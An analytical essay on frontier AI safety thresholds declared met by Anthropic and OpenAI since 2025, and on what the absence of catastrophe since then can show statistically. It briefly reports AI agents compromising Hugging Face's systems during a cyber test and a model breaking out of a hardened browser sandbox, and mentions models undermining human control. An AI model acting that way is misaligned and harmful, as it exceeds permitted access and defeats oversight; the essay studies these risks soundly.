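# What the absence of harm shows after AI danger thresholds are met

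## Which AI danger thresholds have been met, and what followed

Companies that build the most advanced AI models publish safety frameworks, in which they name in advance the abilities that would make a model dangerous. Most of these abilities concern chemical and biological weapons, attacks on computer systems, or the automation of AI research. Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have announced that their models had reached some of the levels named in their frameworks, or that they could no longer rule this out. No known AI-enabled catastrophe has followed. How much anyone can conclude from that depends first on the exact wording of the announcements, several of which were weaker than the headlines about them.

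### Thresholds and triggers

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability beyond which whoever sets it judges a model too risky without further action. A trigger is a condition, usually a capability threshold, that should lead to a specific action once a model meets it. The action may be a halt in training, but more often it is stronger safeguards, which are measures such as refusals, monitoring and account bans that keep a dangerous ability from causing harm.

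OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two capability levels for each area of concern. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI may not release a model with such a capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical capability opens a new kind of route "with no ready precedent", and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development as well. Under the framework, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

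OpenAI classes a model as High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It expects such models to significantly increase the "likelihood and frequency" of terror attacks with biological or chemical weapons, though it puts no number on the increase. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, and OpenAI expects such models to increase the volume of the attacks that already happen. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. At that level OpenAI has committed to "halt further development", but only until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, and the company itself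 decides when it has done so.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped protections into increasingly strict AI Safety Levels (ASL). As Anthropic described the rule in 2025, a model needs the next level of protection if it reaches a threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" that threshold. The second condition allows precautionary activation, in which a developer treats a threshold as met because it can no longer rule that out, without evidence that the model has met it.

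### The record since May 2025

Anthropic was the first to act. On 22 May 2025 it announced ASL-3 protections for its new model, Claude Opus 4 (Crouse 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). The protections aim to stop the model from giving extended help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to stop thieves from copying the model. Anthropic had begun preparing them with its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not require them (Anthropic 2025, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*). The company wrote that it had "not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 capabilities actually require" ASL-3, and it reserved the right to remove the protections if further tests showed that the model did not need them.

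A later post, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), gave the reasoning. Better test results meant that the company could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would give uplift to people with basic scientific training, meaning that using it would increase their chance of completing a harmful task. The same post placed the subject among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios". A company that activates safeguards against an improbable event is not predicting that the event will happen within a year or two.

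OpenAI followed on 17 July 2025 with its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a report on the model's tests and safeguards. ChatGPT agent was a version of the company's chatbot that could operate a web browser and run code. Again as a precaution, OpenAI decided to "treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry, while stating that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. This soon became routine, as OpenAI treated its GPT-5 reasoning model the same way and did so again in August 2026 for updated GPT-5.6 models, by then in cybersecurity too.

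OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026. Its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) gives the same reasoning as the previous summer, saying that the company has no definitive evidence that the model reaches the threshold but "cannot rule out" the possibility, and so is taking a precautionary approach. According to Fortune (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that the coding model was the first "that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", which reads as a finding that the threshold had been met. The system card is the better guide, and an outside evaluation supports it. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes High as "a conservative deployment posture", and reports that the model did well on bounded tasks but completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a harder test of extended operations.

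In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said only that it could "not rule out" the Critical level for Astra, the model released as GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it wrote, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold", and published some of its evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, during which Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by experts, it broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the host computer, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. The threshold refers to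 "many" hardened systems, but the announcement describes one browser and one operating system, so outsiders have to take part of OpenAI's inference on trust.

OpenAI next paused only part of its work. In August it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It had also stopped certain training for two weeks after an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it kept a large training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the incident and the possible Critical level as reasons for stronger safeguards, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay was due to the threshold alone. OpenAI then judged the safeguards sufficient for release, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the accompanying restrictions.

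Anthropic's wording on chemical and biological weapons became firmer over the same months. Its 2026 system cards use two capability levels. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, of 24 July, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat the model as having CB-1 capabilities", and it used similar language for Claude Sonnet 5.5. For Claude Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, Anthropic wrote "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities", short of CB-2, and added that it held the judgement "with some uncertainty". Anthropic thus took a position on whether the model has the capabilities, which "treat" had left open. The judgement still rests on tests and expert opinion, since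 nobody has observed an attacker succeed with the model's help.

Anthropic went a little further when it prepared to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the company's October 2026 registration statement as saying that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully assist people seeking such weapons. Companies write these passages partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the statement is weaker evidence than its blunt wording suggests.

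In November Anthropic released its next model in two versions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 is open to the public and blocks most biology research tasks, while Mythos 5.2 has looser restrictions and is available to vetted organisations that apply. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepted Anthropic's decision that the model falls short of CB-2, but complained that nobody outside the company can tell what result would have changed that decision.

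The same post also quotes an update to the share filing, in which Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. That threshold applies when the company can "observe or expect" a given speed-up, and Anthropic based its determination on "what we expect from future models". The declaration is therefore a forecast and fits neither of the other two categories. Mowshowitz thinks current models already qualify. He cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that progress at Anthropic is about 1.9 times as fast with a newer internal model. The threshold is 2, and the estimate's uncertainty range extends above it.

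### The claim that halt triggers are already met

Scientists and campaigners outside the AI companies have proposed thresholds, often called red lines, that would bind every developer. One public appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, set the end of 2026 as the deadline for making these limits clear, verifiable and firmly enforced. Crossing a red line would lead to a ban or a stop, whereas crossing a threshold in a developer's own framework mostly leads to more safeguards.

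The claim that AI has already crossed these lines comes from individual commentators. *Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, a 2026 forum post, argues that deployed systems already conflict with commonly proposed limits on help with chemical weapons, on acting independently online and on self-replication. The evidence is uneven. AI products now plainly offer independent online action as a feature. On self-replication, the post relies on Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 4.6 had "saturated" most of its automated tests of autonomy. This means the tests can no longer rule out the ability, but it leaves open whether the model has it. On weapons, the post concedes that no clean public measurement shows when novices gained real help.

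Commenters disagreed most sharply about chemistry. One argued that no language model can replace controlled ingredients, specialised equipment and practical experience, and noted that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent roughly $30 million on its production plant. The post's author replied that a small group could get equipment for thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Karl von Wendt, whose earlier list of red lines the post had cited, said he had never meant to define specific lines and had only asked how people could decide when to stop. Because there is no agreed test and no organisation with the authority to apply one, the claim that thresholds have been met rests on one writer's reading of loosely worded proposals.

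### What has followed

By the start of December 2026, AI was not publicly known to have contributed to any mass-casualty event. In October, Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* stated that there was no public evidence that an AI agent had, on its own, started a biological-weapons project, obtained materials, created a dangerous biological agent in a laboratory or released a pathogen. That statement does not cover human attackers who use AI as an adviser, the case for which Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their biological thresholds. For those attackers, the only evidence is the lack of public reports, and governments may know of plots they have not disclosed.

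Smaller harms did occur. OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems while taking a cybersecurity test. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked researchers whose work "could support biological weapons development". In 2025, Anthropic was already tracking uses that included fraud, malware and influence operations. No publicly known case comes near OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

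### The question, stated exactly

Here, "no harm" means that since a trigger was met, no event has occurred in which an AI model's help or its own actions contributed materially to mass casualties, or to damage on the scale of OpenAI's definition. The time since then without such an event is the quiet period. Its length differs from one trigger to the next, as do the grounds for the declaration and the consequence that the level marks.

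| Trigger and date | Grounds | Consequence the level marks | Time elapsed at 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3, Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | Precautionary | People with basic training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 18 months |
| High in biology and chemistry, ChatGPT agent, 17 July 2025 | Precautionary | More frequent chemical or biological terror attacks | 16 months |
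| High in cybersecurity, GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 | Precautionary | A larger volume of existing kinds of cyberattack | Almost 10 months |
| Critical in cybersecurity, GPT-6 Astra, 1 September 2026 | Positive finding | Catastrophe caused by a single actor, for instance through military or industrial systems | 3 months |
| CB-1, Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | Positive finding, with stated uncertainty | People with basic training synthesise a known weapon | 3 months |
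| AI research threshold, Anthropic, November 2026 | Expectation about future models | Faster growth of other dangerous abilities | Weeks |

The longest periods without catastrophe followed the thresholds that were declared met on the weakest claims. For the first 15 months of this record, neither company had claimed more than that it could not rule out a dangerous ability. The two findings that such an ability was present are three months old. The absence of catastrophe is not relevant to the High cyber level, which marks a growth in ordinary attacks. That growth would show up in crime statistics and insurance claims long before it produced a disaster.

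There are four possible explanations for the absence of harm. More than one may be true, and they may differ from one threshold to another. The developers may have set a threshold too low, so that a model can meet it without posing the level of risk it was meant to mark. Safeguards may have stopped or deterred people who would otherwise have done serious harm. The danger may be latent because would-be attackers have not yet learned to use what is available to them. Or too little time may have passed, since attacks of this kind are so rare that a year or two could pass without one even after a large increase in their rate.

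## What it means for a threshold to be set too low

A threshold is calibrated when a model that has just crossed it, and that people can use without extra safeguards, poses roughly the risk the developer had in mind. A threshold set too low is miscalibrated, and so is one set too high, because serious risk then arises before any model meets it.

This definition is hard to apply because it depends on how much risk the developer had in mind, and developers rarely give a figure. They also released the models in the record with extra safeguards, so nobody has observed the situation the definition describes.

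### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) contrasts capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which directly state what probability of a given amount of harm is too high. Older industries already use risk thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. The British nuclear industry treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

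Such a limit expresses a judgement about how much harm people should tolerate, so events can't show that it is wrong, only that something exceeds it. An aircraft exactly at the aviation limit would suffer about ten of these failures in ten billion hours of flight, so fifty would be strong evidence of a fault. The comparable claim for AI would link an ability to a harm rate, the expected number of harmful events per year. For instance, a developer might say that openly selling a model with a given ability will lead to one mass-casualty attack every ten years, which observers could check by counting attacks.

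A capability threshold describes what a model can do and does not by itself imply how often attacks will happen. A model may be able to help a novice make a known pathogen even if no attack follows, and it may lack that ability even if three attacks follow, since the attackers may have managed by other means. Adding that the risk rises "significantly" helps little, because a rise from one attack in 50 years to one in 25 would be significant, yet most years would still pass without an attack. If someone killed thousands with the help of a model below the threshold, most people would conclude that the threshold was too high, but a single such event would not prove that a developer was wrong if it had openly accepted one per century.

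Developers have a reason to avoid stating rates. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk still highly unreliable, and they warn that a formal risk limit gives companies a motive to produce low estimates. As a compromise, they recommend that a company first decide how much risk is too much, then trace how a model could cause harm, and then find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company then mostly relies on. The threshold would be based on a risk figure that later events could test.

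Koessler and colleagues found that companies in 2024 mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely it was to do so. This can make a threshold too strict, because other things may prevent the harm. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) partly sets a risk threshold. He looks for threats with a "substantial likelihood" of more than $10 billion in damage, or a "nontrivial likelihood" of more than $100 billion, but doesn't put numbers on those likelihoods.

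Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to supply the missing numbers. They calculate the expected harm from each kind of attack as follows:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The harm due to AI is the difference between yearly harm with AI and without it. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues conclude that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would stay under a benchmark of $1 billion a year only if safeguards cut effective access to about 1.5% of what the public would otherwise have. This implies that unrestricted public access would add roughly $67 billion of harm a year. Events could contradict that estimate, but the researchers chose many of the inputs themselves, for illustration, and the threshold they finally propose does not depend on the calculation.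 They would set the lowest threshold at the point where a model first completes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. They found the evidence on biology too thin to support any figure, so nobody has derived a defensible rate of harm for the thresholds that have gone longest without observed harm after being met.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that the industry base shared thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and that passing the first threshold should depend on how well people can monitor the model. Perplexity may be a useful common yardstick, but it doesn't measure harm, so no number of years without harm could show that a threshold based on it was set in the wrong place.

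### What a developer means by a crossing

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements and found general agreement that there should be several types of threshold, each with its own purpose. The purposes in the survey were mostly to guide decisions, such as whether to add safeguards or pause development. What a period without harm can show depends on what the developer means by saying that a model has met a threshold. The developer may mean that harm will follow, that it can no longer rule harm out, or that it must start building safeguards now.

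A threshold that serves as a forecast marks the point beyond which a stated kind of harm becomes more frequent unless someone acts. A period without that harm can be evidence against the forecast, and the evidence is stronger if the forecast rate was high and the period was long (calculated in the next section). If the forecast gives no rate, such a period cannot refute it. If a developer predicts harm from an unprotected model and then adds safeguards, the following year does not directly test the prediction.

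A developer that says it "cannot rule out" a danger is describing its own evidence. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains a level of this kind, for models whose reasoning and stealth are such that, without further measures, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". To prove such a statement wrong, a critic would have to show that the developer already had good enough evidence to exclude the danger when it made the statement. A year without harm afterwards doesn't show that. It may help to end the uncertainty later, if many people who wanted to do harm had real access to the model and none succeeded. The developer could then drop its precautions without having been mistaken when it adopted them. In practice, better tests can end the uncertainty much faster than waiting to see whether harm occurs. After further evaluation of Astra, OpenAI went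 from being unable to rule out the Critical level to a positive finding in under four weeks.

An early-warning threshold should be met before any harm occurs, so a lack of harm soon afterward is expected. Karnofsky calls such thresholds tripwires. One of his criteria is that the protections they call for should be difficult to build, since a developer can adopt quick, easy ones as soon as a danger looks plausible. His examples are refusals that users cannot get around, security that keeps thieves from copying a model, and a plan for models that pursue power against their makers' wishes. These may take years to build, so the tripwire has to come well before the harm. OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement is also an early warning. A model reaches it when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and OpenAI says that by then it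 must have made significant progress on the security needed for the Critical level. Google's "alert thresholds" have a similar purpose over a shorter period, flagging that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

A period without harm can show that an early-warning threshold was set too low only if the developer said how much notice it expected the threshold to give. If the developer expected the dangerous ability within a year and ten years pass without it, the threshold was too low. A threshold can also be too low because of the costs it imposes, which can be judged without an attack. Karnofsky argues that protections should prevent more expected damage than they cost, including the benefits lost through delay, and a threshold that forces expensive measures years before they are needed can fail that test. An early-warning threshold is too high if harm arrives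 before the safeguards are ready.

### Four faults that look the same from outside

Even when a period without harm is evidence against a threshold, it does not show what went wrong. Four faults could produce the same record, and each needs a different fix.

A threshold is set too low when a model that meets it has the ability in question, and that ability is the right one to worry about, but at that level it brings less danger than the developer supposed. The remedy is to raise the threshold. A developer can make this mistake by ignoring how likely harm is, as Koessler and colleagues describe. A threshold can also be too high. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, complains that OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity refers to "automating" attacks, although AI might strengthen human attackers enormously before it automates anything. If so, that threshold is too high,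 and a year without disaster might tempt people to raise it further.

If a test wrongly shows that a model has crossed a threshold, the developer needs a better test and can leave the threshold where it is. Small samples can cause this error. Anterola and colleagues calculate that a model which completes a simulated attack in two attempts out of ten could have a true success rate anywhere between about 3% and 56%. Tests can also miss a crossing that has happened. In the same simulation, success rates rise with the computing budget and show no sign of levelling off, so a model that fails every time on a small budget may succeed on a larger one. OpenAI accordingly treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Activating safeguards as a precaution is not a testing error, because the developer has not reported a crossing.

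The ability a test measures may be a poor stand-in for the dangerous one. OpenAI says its automated tests measure "proxies", and it sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a given level. Its biology tests cover the information needed at five stages, from the first idea to the release of an agent, including how to troubleshoot laboratory work. A model could answer every question correctly and its user could still fail in the laboratory. Laboratory trials examine this possibility directly. As a remedy, Karnofsky proposes the "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could run in practice, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. Even then, he writes, a gap remains between passing tests in a controlled setting and raising risk in the real world. He would have developers assume the danger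 at that point, because they would have no practical way left to check.

Finally, the harm may depend on factors that the threshold ignores. Koessler and colleagues list the number of malicious people, their capacity and willingness to use the model, and society's preparedness. A better model may multiply the probability that an attempt succeeds, but if nobody makes an attempt, expected harm is still zero. Raising the threshold does not fix this, since a stronger model does not give people a motive, though it may reduce the money and people that an attacker needs. The developer would have to add a condition, for example about how many groups are known to be seeking such weapons, or accept that the threshold marks only what is possible. A quiet period that depends on a lack of attackers could end when one capable group forms, without any change in the model.

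### The faults in one threshold text

OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry shows how hard it is to tell these faults apart. The framework lists meaningful help for novices as the capability threshold and, in a separate column, more frequent terror attacks as the associated risk.

Even if sixteen months without observed harm suggest that the threshold was too low, nobody can say how far to raise it, because "meaningful" has no number attached. The tests cannot have given a false positive, because OpenAI had said that it lacked definitive evidence that the threshold had been crossed. They may have measured a poor proxy for danger, since much of what they cover is information.

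The missing inputs matter most here, because getting from the threshold column to the risk column requires assuming that some people want to carry out such attacks and are held back by lack of knowledge. If there are very few of them, OpenAI could be right about what the model can do and wrong about the resulting risk. The sixteen months are therefore only weak evidence, and only about the risk column, because that column gives no rate and OpenAI released the models with safeguards.

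### The same quiet year under two wordings

Developers' cyber thresholds differ more in wording than in the danger they describe. OpenAI's text dates from April 2025 and may soon change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. According to Anterola and colleagues, one version of its policy postponed the decision and the February 2026 version dropped the category.

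| Level | What the developer must find | Comparison stated in the level | What a year without extra cyber damage counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and use of flaws that matter in practice | None | Only the accompanying remark that the volume of attacks may grow |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model can find and use unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack | None | Only the accompanying remark that catastrophe could follow |
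| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | A world without generative AI | The finding itself |

Suppose a model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended companies, anyone can use it, and a year passes with no rise in damage. OpenAI's finding would stand, because the model can still do what it did in the tests, but Google's would be in doubt, because Google would have claimed that the model adds harm. Anterola and colleagues also point out that one model can meet OpenAI's High level without meeting Google's. The difference seems at least partly deliberate, since Google DeepMind (2025) said that it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest handling.

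Google's wording is easier to test, but the test would still be poor. Expected harm includes disasters that probably will not happen in any given year. A 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion attack counts as $1 billion of expected harm, although the attack would not happen in 99 years out of 100. The harm must also be compared with a world without generative AI, which nobody can observe any longer. The background damage is uncertain too. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, whereas losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. Even the $67 billion implied by their own model would be too small to detect within that range, although repeating the same survey every year might reveal a change that a single estimate could not. Google tests models before release and infers the harm from their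 abilities instead of waiting for damage figures, so its finding can also contain any of the four faults.

The two frameworks also differ in how a lack of past harm affects safeguards. Google considers the "historical incidence and severity of related events" when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and its safeguards need not be as strong where the data suggest that misuse is unlikely. OpenAI writes that new kinds of risk may need significant safeguards against harms that "have never been realized". The dangers OpenAI tracks are almost certain to have no history of harm, because one of its criteria for tracking a danger is that nobody could bring it about, in that form, with the tools of 2021. Google's approach allows the company to correct a threshold based on experience, but it could also lead the company to relax safeguards because they had worked. Its framework partly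 guards against this by referring to attempted misuse, which a developer can often see in its own records even when the attempt fails. However, those records don't include people whom the safeguards discouraged from trying.

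## How much an uneventful year should change the estimate

A year without harm is evidence against a forecast only to the extent that the forecast made such a year unlikely. Someone who predicted ten AI-assisted attacks a year should drop the prediction after one year without any, while someone who predicted one attack a century has learned almost nothing. A short formula covers both cases using only a harm rate and a length of time.

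### The chance of a quiet period

Let r be the harm rate, in events per year, and let T be the number of years. Assume for now that the rate is constant and that one event doesn't change the chance of another.

Divide the T years into a very large number n of short slices, so short that two events almost never fall into the same one. Each slice has a chance of about rT/n of containing an event, and so a chance of 1 − rT/n of containing none. The period stays quiet only if every slice does, which has a probability of 1 − rT/n multiplied by itself n times. As the slices get shorter, this product settles at a fixed value:

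chance of no event in T years = exp(−rT)

Here exp(x) means 2.718 raised to the power x, and rT is the number of events to expect over the whole period. If rT is 3, the chance of seeing no events is 5%. If it is 1, the chance is 37%, and if it is 0.01, the chance is 99%.

A yearly rate is slightly higher than the yearly probability of at least one event, because some years would contain more than one. A 30% probability corresponds to a rate of about 0.36 events a year. For risks of one or two per cent, the two figures are nearly the same.

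Now suppose that two people disagree about the rate. One believes in a higher rate, r1, and the other in a lower rate, r2. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the quiet period is under one view than under the other:

exp(−r2T) ÷ exp(−r1T) = exp((r1 − r2)T)

An observer multiplies their odds in favour of the lower rate by this ratio. If they began by thinking the two rates equally likely and the ratio is 3, their odds should now be 3 to 1, a 75% probability for the lower rate. Someone who began by strongly favouring the higher rate also multiplies by 3, but may still think the higher rate more likely.

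The ratio is above 1 whenever r1 is larger than r2, so a quiet period always favours the lower rate at least a little. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore false if taken literally, because if an observation would support a hypothesis, failing to make that observation must count against it. The effect can be negligible, and the two likelihoods determine its size.

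Some philosophers doubt that probabilities capture everything that matters about missing evidence. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer argues that geologists who study the deep past are justified in relying on missing evidence even where they had little reason to expect any, because the gap gives them a framework for investigating the other assumptions on which their hypothesis depends. It seems reasonable to use a quiet year in AI the same way. Even if the year hardly changes the odds, it can prompt people to check how many attackers exist or whether safeguards work.

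### What one quiet year is worth

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* provides realistic rates. Its median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% as a baseline, and at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. A year without such an epidemic has a probability of 99.7% at the lower rate and 98.5% at the higher one. The ratio is 1.012 to 1, so one such year would move someone from 50% confidence in the lower rate to 50.3%.

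| Rates compared | Likelihood ratio after one quiet year | Quiet time needed for a ratio of 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% or 1.5% chance a year | 1.012 | About 91 years |
| 0.3% or 30% chance a year | 1.42 | About 3 years |
| 2 or 10 events a year | About 3,000 | About 7 weeks |

The calculation depends only on the difference between the two rates. A fivefold increase in risk, from 0.3% to 1.5% a year, matters a great deal to anyone deciding on safeguards, but it adds only about one expected epidemic every 80 years. Observers can't detect a change of that size from the record before anyone has to decide. A ratio of 3 to 1 is also modest evidence, and reaching 20 to 1 would take almost 250 years without an epidemic.

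By contrast, someone who claimed 30% a year in 2025 would already face some evidence against the claim, and would face substantial evidence by the end of the decade if nothing happened. A claim that events would rise from two a year to ten would fail within months. This is one reason to put numbers on forecasts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage. If yearly estimates of real harm then show no effect, researchers know to review the model.

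### The rates that a quiet period rules out

People often want to know how high the rate could still be, without comparing two particular figures. A common convention is to exclude any rate under which the quiet period would have had less than a 5% chance. Since exp(−3) is about 5%, the excluded rates are those for which rT is greater than 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three:

highest rate not excluded = 3 ÷ T

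The 18 months without a catastrophe since Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections exclude, at 95% confidence, only rates above two catastrophes a year. If the rate were two or more, 18 months would pass without a catastrophe at most one time in twenty. This does not mean that the true rate is near two, or that there is a 95% chance that it is lower. The three months since the two positive findings of September 2026 exclude only rates above 12 a year.

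Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on that risk. The rule of three gives a bound of two events a year, more than 130 times the 1.5% annual risk that the median expert gave for the more dangerous case. Ruling out a 1.5% annual risk by waiting would take 200 years without such an epidemic, assuming the underlying risk stayed the same.

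Engineers met the same problem with self-driving cars. In a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If C is the desired confidence and R is the chance of completing one mile without a death, the number of miles needed without any death is

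n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

where ln is the natural logarithm, the reverse of exp. At 95% confidence the answer is 275 million miles, which is the rule of three with miles in place of years. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then without a death, which was far too few to support any conclusion about deaths.

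Measuring the rate takes much more data than setting an upper bound on it. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a tester would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the death rate to within 20%. That would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Nobody can usefully measure the rate of AI-enabled catastrophes this way, because many catastrophes would have to happen first.

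Injuries are more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes fewer miles. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that self-driving cars did no worse than human drivers. Milder, more common harms from AI also provide evidence faster, as long as they are related to the rare, severe ones.

The comparison with cars makes AI's position look better than it is in two respects. A car company can collect evidence faster by adding cars, but nobody would want more would-be attackers in order to test a threshold. Car engineers can also use other evidence. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, objects that a realistic analysis should estimate how much driving adds to the confidence engineers already have from their precautions, instead of treating the car as completely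 unknown. For AI, that prior confidence would have to come from capability tests and safeguard tests.

### The four explanations compared

The first section listed four possible explanations for the absence of harm: a threshold set too low, safeguards that worked, a latent danger, and too little time. Comparing them requires a rate of harm under each, and the rates below are assumptions chosen for illustration.

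The calculation assumes a different rate of harm for each explanation. If the threshold was too low, the model leaves the rate at its baseline. If the danger is latent, the rate is still at its baseline and will rise once attackers have learned to use the model. If too little time has passed, the rate has already risen by the full amount. If safeguards are working, they prevent nine-tenths of the increase. That share roughly matches a forecast by the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert, who expected protection against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its refusals) and compulsory screening of DNA orders together to cut the yearly risk from 1.25% to 0.4% in one scenario.

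| Explanation | Chance of 18 quiet months if AI can raise the yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.5% | If it can raise it from 0.3% to 30% | If it can raise the rate from 2 to 10 events a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold too low | 99.6% | 99.6% | 5% |
| Safeguards worked | 99.4% | 95.1% | 1.5% |
| Danger latent | 99.6% | 99.6% | 5% |
| Too little time | 97.8% | 58.6% | 0.00003% |

At the first pair of rates, a quiet period is almost equally likely under all four explanations. An observer who gave each a 25% chance in May 2025 should, after 18 quiet months, put "too little time" at 24.7% and each of the other three at about 25.1%. That shift is too small for anyone to notice in their own opinions. People who cite the quiet period as a reason to believe one of the four must be relying on something else.

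The record starts to matter slightly at the second pair of rates, where the same observer would lower the probability of "too little time" from 25% to about 17%. That applies to anyone who had predicted a 30% yearly chance of catastrophe from the moment a model met the threshold.

The last column describes a more common kind of harm. If its rate had already risen to ten a year, 18 months without an event would be extremely surprising. It would be fairly surprising under the other explanations too, since a baseline of two a year should have produced about three events. An observer who saw none would have reason to suspect that events were going unnoticed or that the baseline was wrong.

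A threshold that was too low and a danger that is still latent produce the same record of no harm. The two explanations predict different futures, but more uneventful years can't distinguish them while the danger stays latent. Other evidence might, such as trials of whether novices can do the laboratory work with a model's help.

### Rates that change and opportunities that differ

The formula assumes a constant rate, but AI models have become much more capable since May 2025. If the rate changes, observers have to replace rT with the sum of the yearly rates. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 0.3% and doubles every year. The risks for the first three years add up to 2.1%, and the risk in the fourth year alone is 2.4%. With this growth, each year carries more risk than all the earlier ones combined, so a long record without harm covers years that were safer than the present one.

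Pooling all 18 months as evidence about today's models is a mistake, because most of that time passed before Astra or Claude Mythos 5.1 existed. The lack of observed harm in 2025 is evidence about how much harm that year's models did, with that year's safeguards and users. It is evidence about later models only if there is reason to think the risk has not changed much.

The mailing-list post acknowledges that assumptions of constant conditions are normally wrong, but argues that they show the strongest claim the evidence could support. If the evidence is too weak to support a claim of safety even assuming a constant rate, it will also be too weak if the rate changes.

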